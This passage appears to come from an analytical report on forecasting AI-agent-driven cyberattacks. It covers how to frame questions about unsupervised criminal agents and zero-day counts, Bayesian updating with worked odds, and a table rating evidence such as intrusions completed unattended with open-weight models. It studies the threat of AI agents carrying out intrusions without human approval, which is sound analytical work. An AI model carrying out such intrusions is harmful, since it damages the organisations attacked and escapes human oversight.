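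With conditions this strict, unsupervised attacks could become common without anyone proving that a particular one met them all, because investigators rarely see an operator's instructions. A forecaster should therefore give two probabilities, one that such an attack happens and one that a named organisation reports it clearly enough to settle the question. If the chance of an attack is 80%, and the chance of a clear enough report when one happens is 50%, the probability of a "yes" is 40%.

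Questions about counts avoid some of these difficulties. One such question is whether Google's first published total of zero-days exploited in 2026 will reach 150. Google's average of 11 a month through August implies about 88 by the end of that month, so reaching 150 would take about 62 more in four months, or 15 to 16 a month. That rate is well above the average of about nine before August and well below August's 22, so the answer would help show whether August was unusual. The question has to specify the first published total because Google may revise it, and should define a zero-day as Google does, as a flaw that someone exploited before a public patch was available.

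### What should change a forecast

New evidence should change a forecast only to the extent that it is more likely in one future than in another. In terms of odds:

New odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the answer is yes / chance if it is no)

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that most criminal groups will stop supervising their agents within two years. Another doubling of the time horizon is likely whether or not they do. If a doubling is 1.1 times as likely when supervision is disappearing as when it is not, seeing one raises the forecast only to 32%. Records from many separate groups showing successful attacks after a single instruction might be four times as likely if supervision is disappearing, which would raise the forecast from 30% to 63%.

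| Evidence | Factor | How much it should matter |
|---|---|---|
| The share of intrusions without human approval rises in two samples collected the same way | Attempts per attacker | A lot |
| Criminals complete whole intrusions unattended with open-weight models | Number of attackers, attempts per attacker | A lot |
| Agents working alone do as well as supervised ones against alert human defenders | Chance of success | A lot |
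| Ransom payments or fraud losses rise along with break-ins | Harm per success | A lot for harm, less for supervision |
| Attackers need hours instead of days to do damage after breaking in | Chance of success | Moderately |
| More attack tools are freely available | Number of attackers | A little, unless people are using them |
| Vendors disclose more flaws | None directly | Very little |

The Swiss cybersecurity agency found that the number of AI attack tools freely available online had nearly doubled since October. That is a reason to expect more attackers, but their number may not grow at the same rate, because groups may differ in how many of these tools they use, if any.

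Some evidence should lower a forecast, such as gangs returning to step-by-step approval, or break-ins rising while criminals' income stays flat.

Japan's next figures will be an early test of what caused October's jump in reports. If breaches at a few suppliers caused most of it, reports should fall once those suppliers' clients have reported. If attackers are using agents to break into many separate organisations, reports should stay high, and more of them should come from organisations with no supplier in common.
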